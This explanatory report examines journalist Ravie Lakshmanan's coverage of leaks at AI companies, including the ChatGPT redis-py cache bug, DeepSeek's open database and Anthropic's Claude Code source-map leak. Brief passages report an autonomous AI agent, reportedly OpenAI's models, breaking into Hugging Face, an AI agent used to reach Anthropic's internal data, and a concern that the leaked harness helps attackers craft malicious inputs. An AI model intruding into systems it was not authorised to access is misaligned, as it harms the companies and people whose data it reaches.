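# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on data breaches and leaks at AI companies

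## Who is Ravie Lakshmanan, and what kinds of incident does he report?

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist who covers cybersecurity for The Hacker News, a trade news site for computer security professionals. The site is unrelated to Hacker News, the discussion forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The Hacker News publishes short reports on hacking campaigns, software flaws and data leaks. Since March 2023, its reports have covered incidents at AI providers, meaning companies that build, host or sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Hugging Face. Some were break-ins, while in others the company left a database open or released a file it had meant to keep private.

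The Hacker News's January 2025 article on DeepSeek carries Lakshmanan's byline. The authorship of the site's other articles on these incidents is unconfirmed, so this report credits them to The Hacker News.

### From programming to security news

Lakshmanan was a programmer before he became a reporter. His personal website lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Amrita School of Engineering, programming jobs at the IT services company Infosys and the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University. After graduating, he worked as a data journalist and reporter at Financial Planning, a trade publication, where he covered financial technology, cryptocurrencies and wealth management. He also built news products as a software engineer for the Indian news site Scroll.in. His portfolio includes a spam filter, a tool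 for sending encrypted files between two computers, and a neural network that summarises news articles.

The website is undated, and some of it may be old. It lists him as a senior analyst of open-source intelligence (research that uses publicly available material) at Logically, a company that tracks misinformation, alongside his work for The Hacker News. It is unclear whether he still holds the Logically post. His work for The Hacker News is easier to date because his byline is on *Bitter Hackers Deploy New PapRAT Backdoor in Cyberespionage Campaign Targeting South Asia* (2026), which the site published on 9 November 2026.

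Before that he wrote for The Next Web (TNW), a technology news site. AI companies were not yet a regular source of leaks, but he was already covering similar leaks at other companies. His TNW headlines from around 2019 include one about an open database on Amazon's cloud service that leaked the personal details of customers of PayMyTab, a payments company. Another is about a ransomware gang that got into backup software that hundreds of American dental offices had bought.

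By 2022 he was covering a similar but larger case for The Hacker News, in which the LAPSUS$ extortion group reached Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through an outside contractor called Sitel. The Cyber Post, which reposts his articles, carries his series on Okta. Similar incidents happened at AI providers a few years later, when DeepSeek left a database open and OpenAI lost customer data through a supplier.

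### How the articles come together

A typical article by Lakshmanan is a few hundred words long and starts from a notice published by a company or research published by a security firm. His PapRAT article, for example, draws on an analysis by the security company Fortinet of a malicious program that a spying group called Bitter was using against organisations in South Asia. Lakshmanan describes the three routes by which the program reached its victims, lists its eight commands and the three more in a second version, and links to the site's earlier coverage of the group. He quotes only Fortinet, and his one sentence of assessment, that the group keeps refining its tools, is close to the firm's own conclusions.

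He drew on more sources for the DeepSeek article, *Over 1 Million Log Lines, Secret Keys Leaked* (Lakshmanan, 2025). Its main material comes from Wiz, a cloud security firm, whose researcher Gal Nagli also gave The Hacker News a statement. Lakshmanan also covers DeepSeek's update of 29 January 2025, questions from the Italian and Irish data protection regulators, and newspaper reports on how DeepSeek had trained its models. He notes that it was unclear whether anyone else had found the database and downloaded its contents.

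Neither piece contains much original investigation. Both give the reader a technical finding quickly and in fairly plain words, alongside related facts, but they depend on whoever wrote the underlying document. A security firm sells protection, so it has some interest in making a finding sound dramatic, while a company that has just lost data has an interest in making it sound mild. An article based on a single account has the same slant as that account, so it is worth reading the primary documents too.

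The company's account can also change. In the Okta series, an early article gave Okta's estimate that the breach might have affected nearly 2.5% of its customers. After Okta finished its investigation, a later headline gave the number as two customers and attributed it to the company ("Okta Says"). Both articles accurately reported what Okta had announced at the time.

The site sometimes revises an article instead of writing a new one. The Hacker News (2026) did this with its article on the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, adding a note that the latest changes were made on 3 April. One passage describes five suspicious software packages, with names copied from Anthropic's internal ones, as traps set by attackers for people trying to use the leaked code. According to a later passage, Anthropic itself appears to have reserved those names to stop attackers from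 using them. Both passages remain, so a reader who stops after the first will be misled.

Lakshmanan's articles are news reports, and he does not argue a thesis about AI companies in them. Readers can only infer his views from what he selects and emphasizes, and from the occasional phrase that expresses a judgment. In the DeepSeek article, he calls the company "buzzy" and gives generous space to Nagli's complaint that people worry about futuristic AI threats while the real dangers often come from basic mistakes, such as accidentally leaving a database open. That emphasis is consistent with his years of earlier reporting on open databases.

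Similar touches appear in the articles whose authorship is unconfirmed. The Hacker News called the Claude Code leak Anthropic's "second major blunder" within a week. GajShield's *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) excerpts The Hacker News's July 2026 article on a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. That article opens with "In an ironic twist". In its report on an earlier breach at the same company, The Hacker News (2024) noted that Hugging Face had not disclosed how many users the breach affected, which is the most useful of these touches because it identifies missing information.

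None of this is strong evidence of Lakshmanan's own views. An editor may have written the headlines or sharpened a phrase. The choice of stories is also weak evidence, because a site that covers all of computer security would have reported a leak at OpenAI or Anthropic whatever its reporters thought of the company.

### Terms for what went wrong

Journalists and companies use words such as "leak", "breach" and "incident" loosely, so six terms need fixed meanings. An imaginary dental practice can illustrate all six.

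A data exposure occurs when data becomes visible to people who should not see it, whether or not anyone takes it. For example, a medical practice exposes data if it leaves an unlocked cabinet of patient files in the waiting room. A breach occurs when someone gains access to systems or data without authorisation, like a burglar who gets into the office at night and reads the files. A vulnerability is a flaw, such as a back door lock that any key will open, that could allow a breach or an exposure, whether or not anyone has used it.

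A credential is a password, API key or token that proves to a system who is requesting access. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another, and an API key identifies the customer to serve and bill. A credential works like an office door key, except that a thief can copy it without the owner noticing anything missing.

The two remaining terms involve outside companies. A vendor incident is a breach at an outside company that holds data for the AI provider. If thieves rob the accountant who keeps the practice's patient addresses, the locks at the practice make no difference. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install from someone else, as when the practice installs a routine update to its appointment program and the update contains spying code. The Hacker News described a real case in its Claude Code article. For about three hours on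 31 March 2026, people who installed or updated Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages, may also have downloaded a tampered version of Axios, a component that programs use to make web requests. The tampered version gave an attacker remote control of the machine. (The component is unrelated to the news outlet Axios.)

One event can involve several of these. In March 2023, for example, a vulnerability in open-source software exposed data at ChatGPT without any intruder.

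The distinctions matter most when a company describes its own incident. Anthropic's spokesperson called the Claude Code leak a packaging issue and "not a security breach", according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). OpenAI told customers that the theft of data from Mixpanel, its web analytics provider, was not a breach of OpenAI's systems. Both statements are correct under the definitions above, since the first case was a data exposure and the second a vendor incident, but the source code still became public and an attacker still obtained customer data.

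### What an AI provider holds

Conversations are the most personal data an AI provider holds. People type medical worries, draft contracts and unfinished code into chatbots, and providers commonly store these exchanges so that users can return to them. Even a list of conversation titles can reveal a lot about someone.

Paying customers also provide billing details. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed that in the March 2023 incident, others may have been able to see payment-related information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

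Providers hold their own credentials and often their customers' too. For instance, users host AI applications on Hugging Face's Spaces service, and many of those applications need keys to log in to other services. A thief who breaches one company can therefore gain access to accounts at others. Unlike a leaked conversation, a stolen key can be made useless, because its owner can cancel it and issue a new one. Hugging Face revoked a number of tokens after the 2024 breach.

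Source code is the instructions that programmers write to make a product work. The Hacker News described the Claude Code leak as a blueprint for Anthropic's competitors. The security company Straiker worried that attackers, who previously had to guess, could now study exactly how data moves through the tool and design malicious inputs to suit.

Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and they largely determine what it can do. Anyone who copies a closed model's weights and has enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. This concern does not apply in the same way to models whose developers publish the weights, but it does apply to private models that customers store on a platform. In April 2024, researchers at Wiz warned that an attacker who compromised Hugging Face could reach such private models.

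A later incident suggests how one provider ranks these holdings. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached some sales, human resources and IT data, including Slack messages and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic said they had not accessed its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, presumably because it expected people to worry about those. Employees whose salaries were in the files might have been more concerned about the pay data.

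### The incidents

The main record covers seven incidents between March 2023 and July 2026. ChatGPT users first noticed the March 2023 incident when other people's conversation histories appeared in their accounts (Paganini, 2023). Outsiders also drew public attention to Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had left close to 3,000 files publicly available, and days later the security researcher Chaofan Shou flagged the Claude Code leak.

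In the breaches, by contrast, the company under attack noticed first. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion itself and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's models, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. Victims are more likely to notice a break-in first because the traces are mostly in their own records, whereas anyone can find data left in the open.

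The table's Mixpanel data comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI suffers a data leak after third-party analytics vendor Mixpanel was compromised*. The publication dates of the two earliest Hacker News articles come from Vumetric's *OpenAI Reveals Redis Bug Behind ChatGPT User Data Exposure Incident* (2023) and *AI Company Hugging Face Detects Unauthorized Access to Its Spaces Platform* (2024), which reproduce the articles' opening lines.

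| Date of incident | Company | Data involved | Who found it | Hacker News article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | OpenAI | Titles and possibly first messages of other users' chats; some subscribers' billing details | ChatGPT users | 25 March 2023; byline unconfirmed |
| Late May 2024 | Hugging Face | Credentials stored in Spaces (suspected) | Hugging Face | 1 June 2024; byline unconfirmed |
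| January 2025 | DeepSeek | More than a million log lines, with chat history and secret keys | Wiz | 30 January 2025; **Lakshmanan's byline confirmed** |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, through Mixpanel | Names, email addresses and approximate locations of API users | Mixpanel | None known |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Close to 3,000 files, including a draft about an unreleased model | Reported by Fortune | Brief mention in the Claude Code article |
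| 31 March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of Claude Code: nearly 2,000 files, more than 512,000 lines | Chaofan Shou | April 2026, updated 3 April; byline unconfirmed |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Some internal datasets and service credentials | Hugging Face | 20 July 2026; byline unconfirmed |

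## What went wrong in ChatGPT in March 2023?

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their sidebar. OpenAI took the service offline that day and published an explanation on 24 March. A flaw in open-source software caused the problem, and a change OpenAI made to its server early on 20 March had made it more likely to occur.

### How one user's data reached another

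OpenAI keeps copies of user information in a cache, a faster temporary store, so that its servers do not have to query the main database for every request. The cache runs on Redis, an open-source program, and OpenAI's servers communicate with it through redis-py, an open-source Python library.

Opening a new connection to the cache for each request would waste time, so redis-py maintains a shared pool of open connections. The program takes a connection from the pool for each request and returns it afterwards. Each connection behaves like two queues, one for requests to the cache and one for its replies. The replies aren't labelled with the request they answer, so the program assumes that the next reply in the queue answers the request it has just sent.

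That works as long as every request collects its reply. The trouble starts when the server cancels a request after sending it but before reading the answer. The cache still replies, and redis-py used to put the connection back in the pool with that reply waiting in it. Suppose that two users, Marta and Joel, open ChatGPT within a few seconds of each other:

| Step | What happens | Replies waiting on the connection |
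|---|---|---|
| 1 | The server asks the cache for Marta's chat titles | None yet |
| 2 | Marta reloads the page, and the server cancels her request | Marta's titles, which arrive a moment later |
| 3 | The connection goes back to the pool, and the server uses it to ask for Joel's titles | Marta's titles, then Joel's |
| 4 | The server reads the first reply in the queue and shows it to Joel | Joel's titles |

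Joel now has Marta's titles in his sidebar, and his own will go to whoever uses the connection next. *Off by 1*, a report to the maintainers of redis-py by a developer with the username drago-balto, reproduced this error in a few lines of code. The program stored the word "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar, cancelled a request for foo, and then requested bar. It got "foo". Next it sent a ping, a test command that should produce the reply "PONG", and the test failed because the next reply on the connection was "bar". When it then requested foo, it got "PONG".

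Most of these errors did little harm. The cache holds several kinds of data, and according to OpenAI, a leftover reply was usually the wrong kind for the request, which produced an error message. If Joel had asked for his billing details, for example, the program could not have used a list of chat titles, and he would have seen an error and tried again. The server passed on a leftover reply only when it was of the expected type. OpenAI has since added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, so Joel would now get an error instead of Marta's titles.

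A cancellation corrupts a connection only if it falls in the short gap between sending a request and reading the reply, so the fault should normally be rare. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, giving the existing flaw many more chances to occur. To use invented figures, if one cancellation in a thousand falls in the gap, a rise from 1,000 to 100,000 cancellations an hour increases corrupted connections from one an hour to a hundred. OpenAI did not disclose what the change was or how large the spike became.

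### What other users could see

Chat titles were the most noticeable part of the exposure. OpenAI also said that the first message of a new conversation might have appeared in another user's chat history if both users were active around the same time.

The company then found that the same fault could have revealed billing details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. These were the subscriber's name, email address and payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card. Full card numbers did not appear.

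Another subscriber could have seen these details in two ways. Some subscription confirmation emails went to the wrong people, showing the card type and last four digits. The full set of details might have appeared to a subscriber who clicked "My account" and then "Manage my subscription". Both kinds of exposure were possible between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time. Because someone had to open a misdirected email or visit that page, OpenAI believed that the number of users whose data reached another person was "extremely low".

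OpenAI's figure of 1.2% is the share of ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during those nine hours whose billing details might have been visible. OpenAI did not say how many people that was or how many subscribers were active. If 50,000 were active, 1.2% would be 600 people, and if 500,000 were active, it would be 6,000.

An absolute number later came out for Italy, where OpenAI said it had emailed 440 people, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision on the case by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. A user first alerted OpenAI at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time, almost seven hours after the server change, according to the same document. Much of the window fell at night in California, but in Italy it ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m.

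The exposure may also have started before 20 March. OpenAI conceded that it could have misdirected emails and shown wrong account pages before then, although it had not confirmed any cases. Several people wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had seen strangers' chat titles weeks earlier. One had produced the error two or three times in January by reloading the page before ChatGPT could answer, which is how Marta's request went wrong in the example. Another had reported the problem on OpenAI's own forum on 16 March and got no response.

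These accounts are unverified, and some commenters remembered a different explanation from the time, that ChatGPT had invented the titles when the real data failed to load. Earlier cases are still likely, because the flaw was already in the library before the server change made it occur more often.

### What Lakshmanan reported and left out

The Hacker News published its article on 25 March, the day after OpenAI's post. The article is almost certainly by Ravie Lakshmanan, because a machine-reworded copy has the byline "Rabbi Lakshmanan", evidently a garbled "Ravie".

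Lakshmanan gets the essentials right, and his news story summarizes a fairly technical post well in a few hundred words. He explains that cancelled requests could corrupt a connection and return an unrelated user's data, and reports that a mistaken server change by OpenAI made the problem worse. He also lists the billing details, notes that full card numbers were safe, and mentions the new check on data from the cache.

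Lakshmanan wrote that the fault might have revealed payment information of "1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers on March 20", between 1 and 10 a.m. This is less exact than OpenAI's statement, which specified subscribers who were active in that period. Without that condition, a reader could easily take the figure as a share of all subscribers, which would mean more people.

Lakshmanan also left out the two ways a subscriber could have seen the data, OpenAI's belief that very few people were affected, and its admission that there might have been earlier cases. Without the estimate, the incident looks somewhat worse than OpenAI thought it was, and readers could assume everything happened in one morning because the admission is missing. The admission would probably have been more useful to readers than the estimate, since someone who had received a puzzling confirmation email in February would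 have wanted to know about it.

### Was it a Redis bug?

The fault was in redis-py, which put connections back in the pool with replies still waiting. Redis was working properly, returning the right replies in the right order. The headline of Lakshmanan's article gives the cause as a "Redis Bug", though Lakshmanan correctly names redis-py further down. The headline might have needlessly worried companies that used Redis with a different library.

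OpenAI's responsibility is harder to judge. One commenter on the Hacker News forum objected that OpenAI had mentioned an open-source library in the first line of its statement, even though such libraries come without any warranty. Others replied that the bug was in the library and that naming it helped its other users. Both sides have a point. OpenAI did disclose its server change, but only in the last item of a nine-item technical list, which many readers will not have reached.

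The maintainers of redis-py had already received warnings about this kind of fault. In *Connections are left in an invalid state on interrupt*, a developer called Chronial (2019) described connections that became unusable after an interruption, and then noticed that someone had reported the same thing in 2013. Another report, *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, followed in December 2022 on GitHub, the site where developers maintain the library. OpenAI was using software with a known weakness, though the company may not have known about it.

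The Italian decision contains two explanations. Its account of the facts attributes the incident to the configuration of OpenAI's systems for distributing traffic and to errors in some lines of code. Its calculation of the fine describes a bug in an open-source library. The evidence for the library bug is strong, because drago-balto reproduced it without using any of OpenAI's systems. "A redis-py bug, made much worse by a change at OpenAI" would be a fairer description than "a Redis bug".

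Lakshmanan also reported that, according to OpenAI's post, the bug was fixed. In the public version of redis-py, the first fix was incomplete. It covered pipelines, which are batches of commands sent together, but a cancelled single command could still leave a reply behind. In *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* on GitHub, drago-balto showed that version 4.5.3, which contained the first fix, still had the problem, which version 4.5.4 solved.

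This is why there are two public security advisories. OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, dates from 26 March and began as a response to the reports about ChatGPT. It rates the flaw as low severity (3.7 out of 10), partly because it would be hard to exploit on purpose. OSV's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023) covers the wider problem, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023) attributes the second advisory to "an incomplete fix". Both appeared the day after Lakshmanan's article, so he could not have used them.

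OpenAI had also written that the bug occurred only in the part of redis-py that works with Redis Cluster, which spreads a cache over several machines. That was too narrow, because drago-balto's tests triggered the bug in the ordinary part of the library. Companies that did not use Redis Cluster therefore also had reason to update. OpenAI had tested its own fix and added the check on whose data the cache returned, so its mistake about Redis Cluster does not mean that ChatGPT was still exposing data after 24 March.

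### Nagli's account-takeover flaw

The second half of Lakshmanan's article covers a separate problem that also involved a cache. Gal Nagli, who would later find DeepSeek's open database, then ran a security company called Shockwave. He discovered that an attacker could take over someone's ChatGPT account, read the chat history and see the billing information without the owner noticing.

The cache in this case was public. Many websites store copies of shared files, such as the style sheets that set a page's fonts and colours, on servers around the world so that pages load quickly. Everyone receives the same copy, so it should never contain anything personal. Nagli found that he could write a link that looked like a request for a style sheet but fetched a private reply from ChatGPT. If a logged-in user clicked the link, the public cache stored the reply, including a token that proved the user's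 identity. An attacker could then fetch the stored copy and use the token to get into the account. OpenAI fixed this by telling the caching server not to store such replies, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT*.

Lakshmanan reports that, according to Nagli, OpenAI fixed the flaw within two hours of his responsible disclosure. No one is known to have used it to steal data. Lakshmanan treats the flaw as separate from the events of 20 March. The technology site Voicebot, in *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Security Vulnerability That Caused Extended Downtime* (2023), claimed that OpenAI had taken ChatGPT down that day to fix the flaw Nagli reported. But the same article reproduces a post from 24 March in which Nagli wrote that he had reported it a few hours earlier.

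### The Italian fine and its annulment

The Garante opened an investigation after press reports about the chat titles. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. Beyond the exposure, it objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people how it used their data, lacked a legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. It was also concerned that ChatGPT could give false information about people. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, including clearer privacy notices, an age check and an information campaign in the Italian media.

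The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published that December. Only €320,000 of this was for failing to notify the Garante of the March 2023 incident. Another €9 million was for the problems with legal basis, transparency and age checks. The remaining €5.68 million was for running the information campaign without first agreeing its content with the Garante.

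The notification dispute was about which regulator OpenAI should have told. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company must normally report a personal data breach to the competent authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The law defines "breach" more broadly than this report does and includes accidental disclosures. OpenAI notified the Irish authority on 23 March, within the time limit, and included the number of people potentially affected in each country. It was about to open an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the Irish authority would share the information with the other authorities.

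The Garante rejected this argument. Under the one-stop shop arrangement, a company with its main European office in one member state can deal mostly with that state's authority. Chiara (2025) explains in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* that the Garante held this arrangement did not apply because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the incident. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the decision, *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), OpenAI should therefore have reported the incident separately to the authority of each European country where it affected people.

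Still, the Garante rated this violation as low in severity because few Italians were affected, the data was ordinary, and OpenAI had fixed the problem quickly and had at least told the Irish authority.

The Hacker News' *Italy Fines OpenAI €15 Million for ChatGPT GDPR Data Privacy Violations* (2024) mentions OpenAI's failure to notify the Italian authority, the Garante, alongside the other violations. This is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had told no regulator. The article also states that the Garante had "found" violations nearly a year earlier, but in January 2024 it had only notified OpenAI of alleged violations, and the company had yet to submit its defence.

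OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a financial guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it made it. The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. In the court's view, the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland at that point.

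The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before that date, such as the missed notification, and that only continuing violations had to go to Ireland. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. The judge noted that the opinion described the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, which does not exclude completed ones. An authority could keep a case only if it had already reached a final decision when the company's establishment changed, and the Garante had not.

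The court decided the case on that point and did not rule on OpenAI's other objections, including the one about notification, so it remains undecided whether OpenAI broke the law by notifying only Ireland. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's note *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) correctly calls the ruling a procedural defeat for the Garante, though one with much the same practical effect as losing on the merits. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which appeared the day after the ruling and before the court's full reasoning was public, misleadingly described it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision.

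The Garante has temporarily replaced the decision on its website with a notice about the judgment. Anyone who has read only The Hacker News's December 2024 article will believe the fine still stands.

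## What did DeepSeek and Anthropic expose by their own mistakes?

DeepSeek in January 2025 and Anthropic in March 2026 made private material public through mistakes in their own settings, whereas the ChatGPT exposure began with a flaw in a library that OpenAI had not written.

### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek exposed a database of logs, the records that a service keeps of its own activity. Anyone who found the address could open the database in a web browser. A company normally puts a database behind a firewall that accepts connections only from its own machines, and also requires a password or another credential, but DeepSeek had done neither.

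In January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot rose to the top of the app stores, researchers at Wiz found one of the company's databases exposed online after searching for only minutes. They listed about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses, most of which looked harmless, such as the chatbot itself and a status page. They then tried ports (numbered entry points on a server) other than 80 and 443, the ones websites usually use. On two of the addresses, ports 8123 and 9000 led to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies often use to store and search logs. Nir Ohfeld, Wiz's head of vulnerability research, said in WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data* that databases like this usually take hours to find, but this one was "at the front door".

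ClickHouse comes with a web page where users can type commands. Wiz's researchers typed `SHOW TABLES`, which lists what a database contains, and found a table of more than a million log entries dating from 6 January. The entries included chats in plain text, API keys, and details of DeepSeek's internal services and folders. A stranger could have searched the table for "resignation" and found a user's question about how to word a resignation letter. The chats that the researchers saw were all in Chinese, and they did not estimate how many people had written them. There were probably far fewer than a million conversations, since a service also logs routine operations.

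The keys created a different risk, because a thief could have used a customer's API key to run up charges on that customer's account. Visitors also had full control of the database, so they could have altered or deleted entries. Depending on DeepSeek's settings, they might have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. The exposure of chats and keys is well established, but access to the server's files is only plausible, because Wiz listed what was in the database and did not try to go further.

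Wiz did not know whom to tell at DeepSeek, so on 29 January its researchers wrote to every company email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour, according to WIRED. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* gives the time more loosely as "within hours". DeepSeek did not respond to either publication's questions, and it has made no known public statement about the database.

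Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether anyone else copied the data. In *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, Satter reported for Reuters that Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, thought others had found the database too because it was so easy to find. That is a sensible guess but not evidence of a theft. It is also unclear how long the database was open. The oldest logs were 23 days old when DeepSeek closed it, but the company could have opened it to the internet at any point in those weeks.

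### Lakshmanan's article and Wiz's account

Lakshmanan published his article on 30 January, the day after Wiz's blog post, and improved on Wiz's account of contacting DeepSeek. Wiz wrote that it had disclosed the problem to DeepSeek, "which promptly secured the exposure", which suggests that the two companies had been in touch. Lakshmanan wrote that DeepSeek closed the security hole after Wiz's "attempts" to contact it, which fits better with WIRED's report that nobody answered.

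Lakshmanan left out the date of the earliest logs and the fact that the chats were in plain text. He repeated Wiz's warning about "potential privilege escalation", which means that an intruder might turn limited access into wider powers, but he didn't explain the term or mention that Wiz had not tested this. A reader could think the researchers had shown more than they had. His sentence about whether "other malicious actors" had downloaded the data also accidentally implies that Wiz was a malicious actor.

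The most misleading part is where Lakshmanan places DeepSeek's statement of 29 January that it had identified "the issue" and was working on a fix. The statement comes straight after a passage about attacks that had forced DeepSeek to pause new registrations, and it most likely refers to those attacks. But Wiz raised the alarm on the same day, and the article is about an open database, so many readers will assume that DeepSeek had acknowledged the database.

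### Anthropic's unpublished files

Anthropic's first exposure of March 2026 also involved a data store that anyone could access. The company publishes parts of its website through a content management system, a program for writing and posting web pages. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that this system gave the public access to close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had separately found the files.

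The files included an apparent draft announcement of a new model and plans for an invitation-only meeting of chief executives in Europe. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Security Lapse Exposes Unreleased AI Model Details* also mentions images about an employee's parental leave. The file total includes every image and PDF, so it is a poor measure of how much was sensitive.

The draft announcement, found in an unsecured store, described a model known internally as Mythos and Capybara, which was larger and more capable than Opus, then Anthropic's top range. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft also warned that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

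Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system. AllMind AI's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, a summary of Fortune's report, adds that Anthropic secured the files after Fortune contacted it, and that the company said customer data and its core infrastructure were unaffected.

### How Claude Code's source code got out

Five days later, Anthropic exposed something larger. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, runs on a programmer's computer and uses Anthropic's Claude models. The company distributes it through npm, a public package registry, as code that is hard for people to read.

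A programmer might write a function called `calculateBill(customer, hours)`. Before release, a tool called a bundler combines thousands of files into one and shortens the names, so the function might become `a(b,c)`. It still works, but its purpose is no longer obvious. If the program crashes, its developers can find which original line failed by using a source map, a debugging file that matches each part of the bundled program to the original code. A source map can also contain the original code itself.

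Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code's npm package included a 59.8 MB source map that gave access to about 513,000 lines of code in 1,906 files, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026). Developers normally keep source maps private, but Anthropic's bundler, Bun, made one by default, and nobody had added a rule to leave it out of the package. Chaofan Shou pointed this out on X on 31 March. Anthropic withdrew the version and sent takedown notices to sites hosting copies, but by then people had copied the code thousands of times.

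Accounts differ on where the code was. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* places the full text inside the source map, while Axios and the security company Zscaler report that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Both may be true, because the map had room for about 117 characters per line of code, enough to hold the text, and the archive may have been a second copy. If the archive was public, Anthropic made two mistakes by shipping the map and leaving the storage open.

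Anthropic had made this kind of mistake before. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025. Paz thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks in 2026, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had. That is not very reassuring, because it means the checks ran and missed a 59.8 MB file of a type that had caused trouble a year earlier. SOCRadar's *Claude Code Leak* (2026) recommends an automatic test that stops a release if the package contains any source map, which would have caught the file.

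### What the code showed

The leak exposed the harness, as the software around the model is often called. This software gives the model instructions, lets it read files and run commands, and determines when to ask the user for permission. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so the leak was useful to competitors. Zscaler counted 44 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), more than 20 of them for features Anthropic had not released.

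One of these, KAIROS, would keep Claude Code running in the background, where it could fix errors and send notifications without waiting for an instruction. The Hacker News wrote that a related "dream" feature would let Claude "constantly think in the background to develop ideas". Trend Micro describes the feature more modestly, saying that the tool reorganises its saved notes about a project while the user is idle. Axios, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, gives an account closer to Trend Micro's, in which Claude reviews its latest session for lessons it could use later.

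"Undercover Mode", which became public through a leak, was for Anthropic employees who contributed to public software projects. It instructed Claude to keep internal information, such as the code names of unreleased models, out of its descriptions of changes. The Hacker News presented this as a way to make "stealth" contributions, and the instruction "Do not blow your cover" somewhat supports that reading, but the main purpose seems to have been to prevent leaks.

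The code also contained a defence against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Claude Code sends the model a list of tools it can use, such as one for opening files. The defence could add invented tools to that list, so a competitor that trained its own model on the traffic would teach it about tools that do not exist. Exposing the method presumably made the fake tools easier to filter out.

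SOCRadar cautioned that unfinished code is not a product plan, and some of these features may never appear. The commercial damage was probably moderate. Outside developers had already worked out much of how Claude Code operated, so competitors mainly learned, as Axios noted, which features Anthropic was working on.

The leak did not include model weights, so someone with the code would still need access to Claude or another model. Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, and Zscaler also said that user data was not exposed.

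### Was it a security breach?

Anthropic accurately described the leak as "not a security breach". The company had put the wrong material in version 2.1.88 of a public npm package, which anyone had permission to download.

The open data stores are harder to classify, because anyone could read Anthropic's unpublished files or DeepSeek's logs without a stolen password, but neither company had given the public permission to do so. "Exposure" is the better term for both cases, because the companies themselves left the data unprotected, though under a strict definition Wiz committed a harmless breach when it ran commands on DeepSeek's database. DeepSeek's mistake was more dangerous for users, whose chats and keys were in the database, whereas Anthropic mostly exposed its own secrets.

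Still, "not a security breach" describes only how the code got out. Users can't tell from that phrase what strangers might do with the code, and some strangers acted within a day.

### Fake copies that spread malware

Criminals took advantage of interest in the leaked code by offering a fake copy. Zscaler found a GitHub page that claimed to offer a working version of Claude Code with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. The page appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". Its download contained a Windows program that installed two pieces of malware, Vidar and GhostSocks. Vidar steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the tokens that keep people logged in to websites. GhostSocks routes criminals' internet traffic through the victim's computer, so it appears to come from the victim's home or office.

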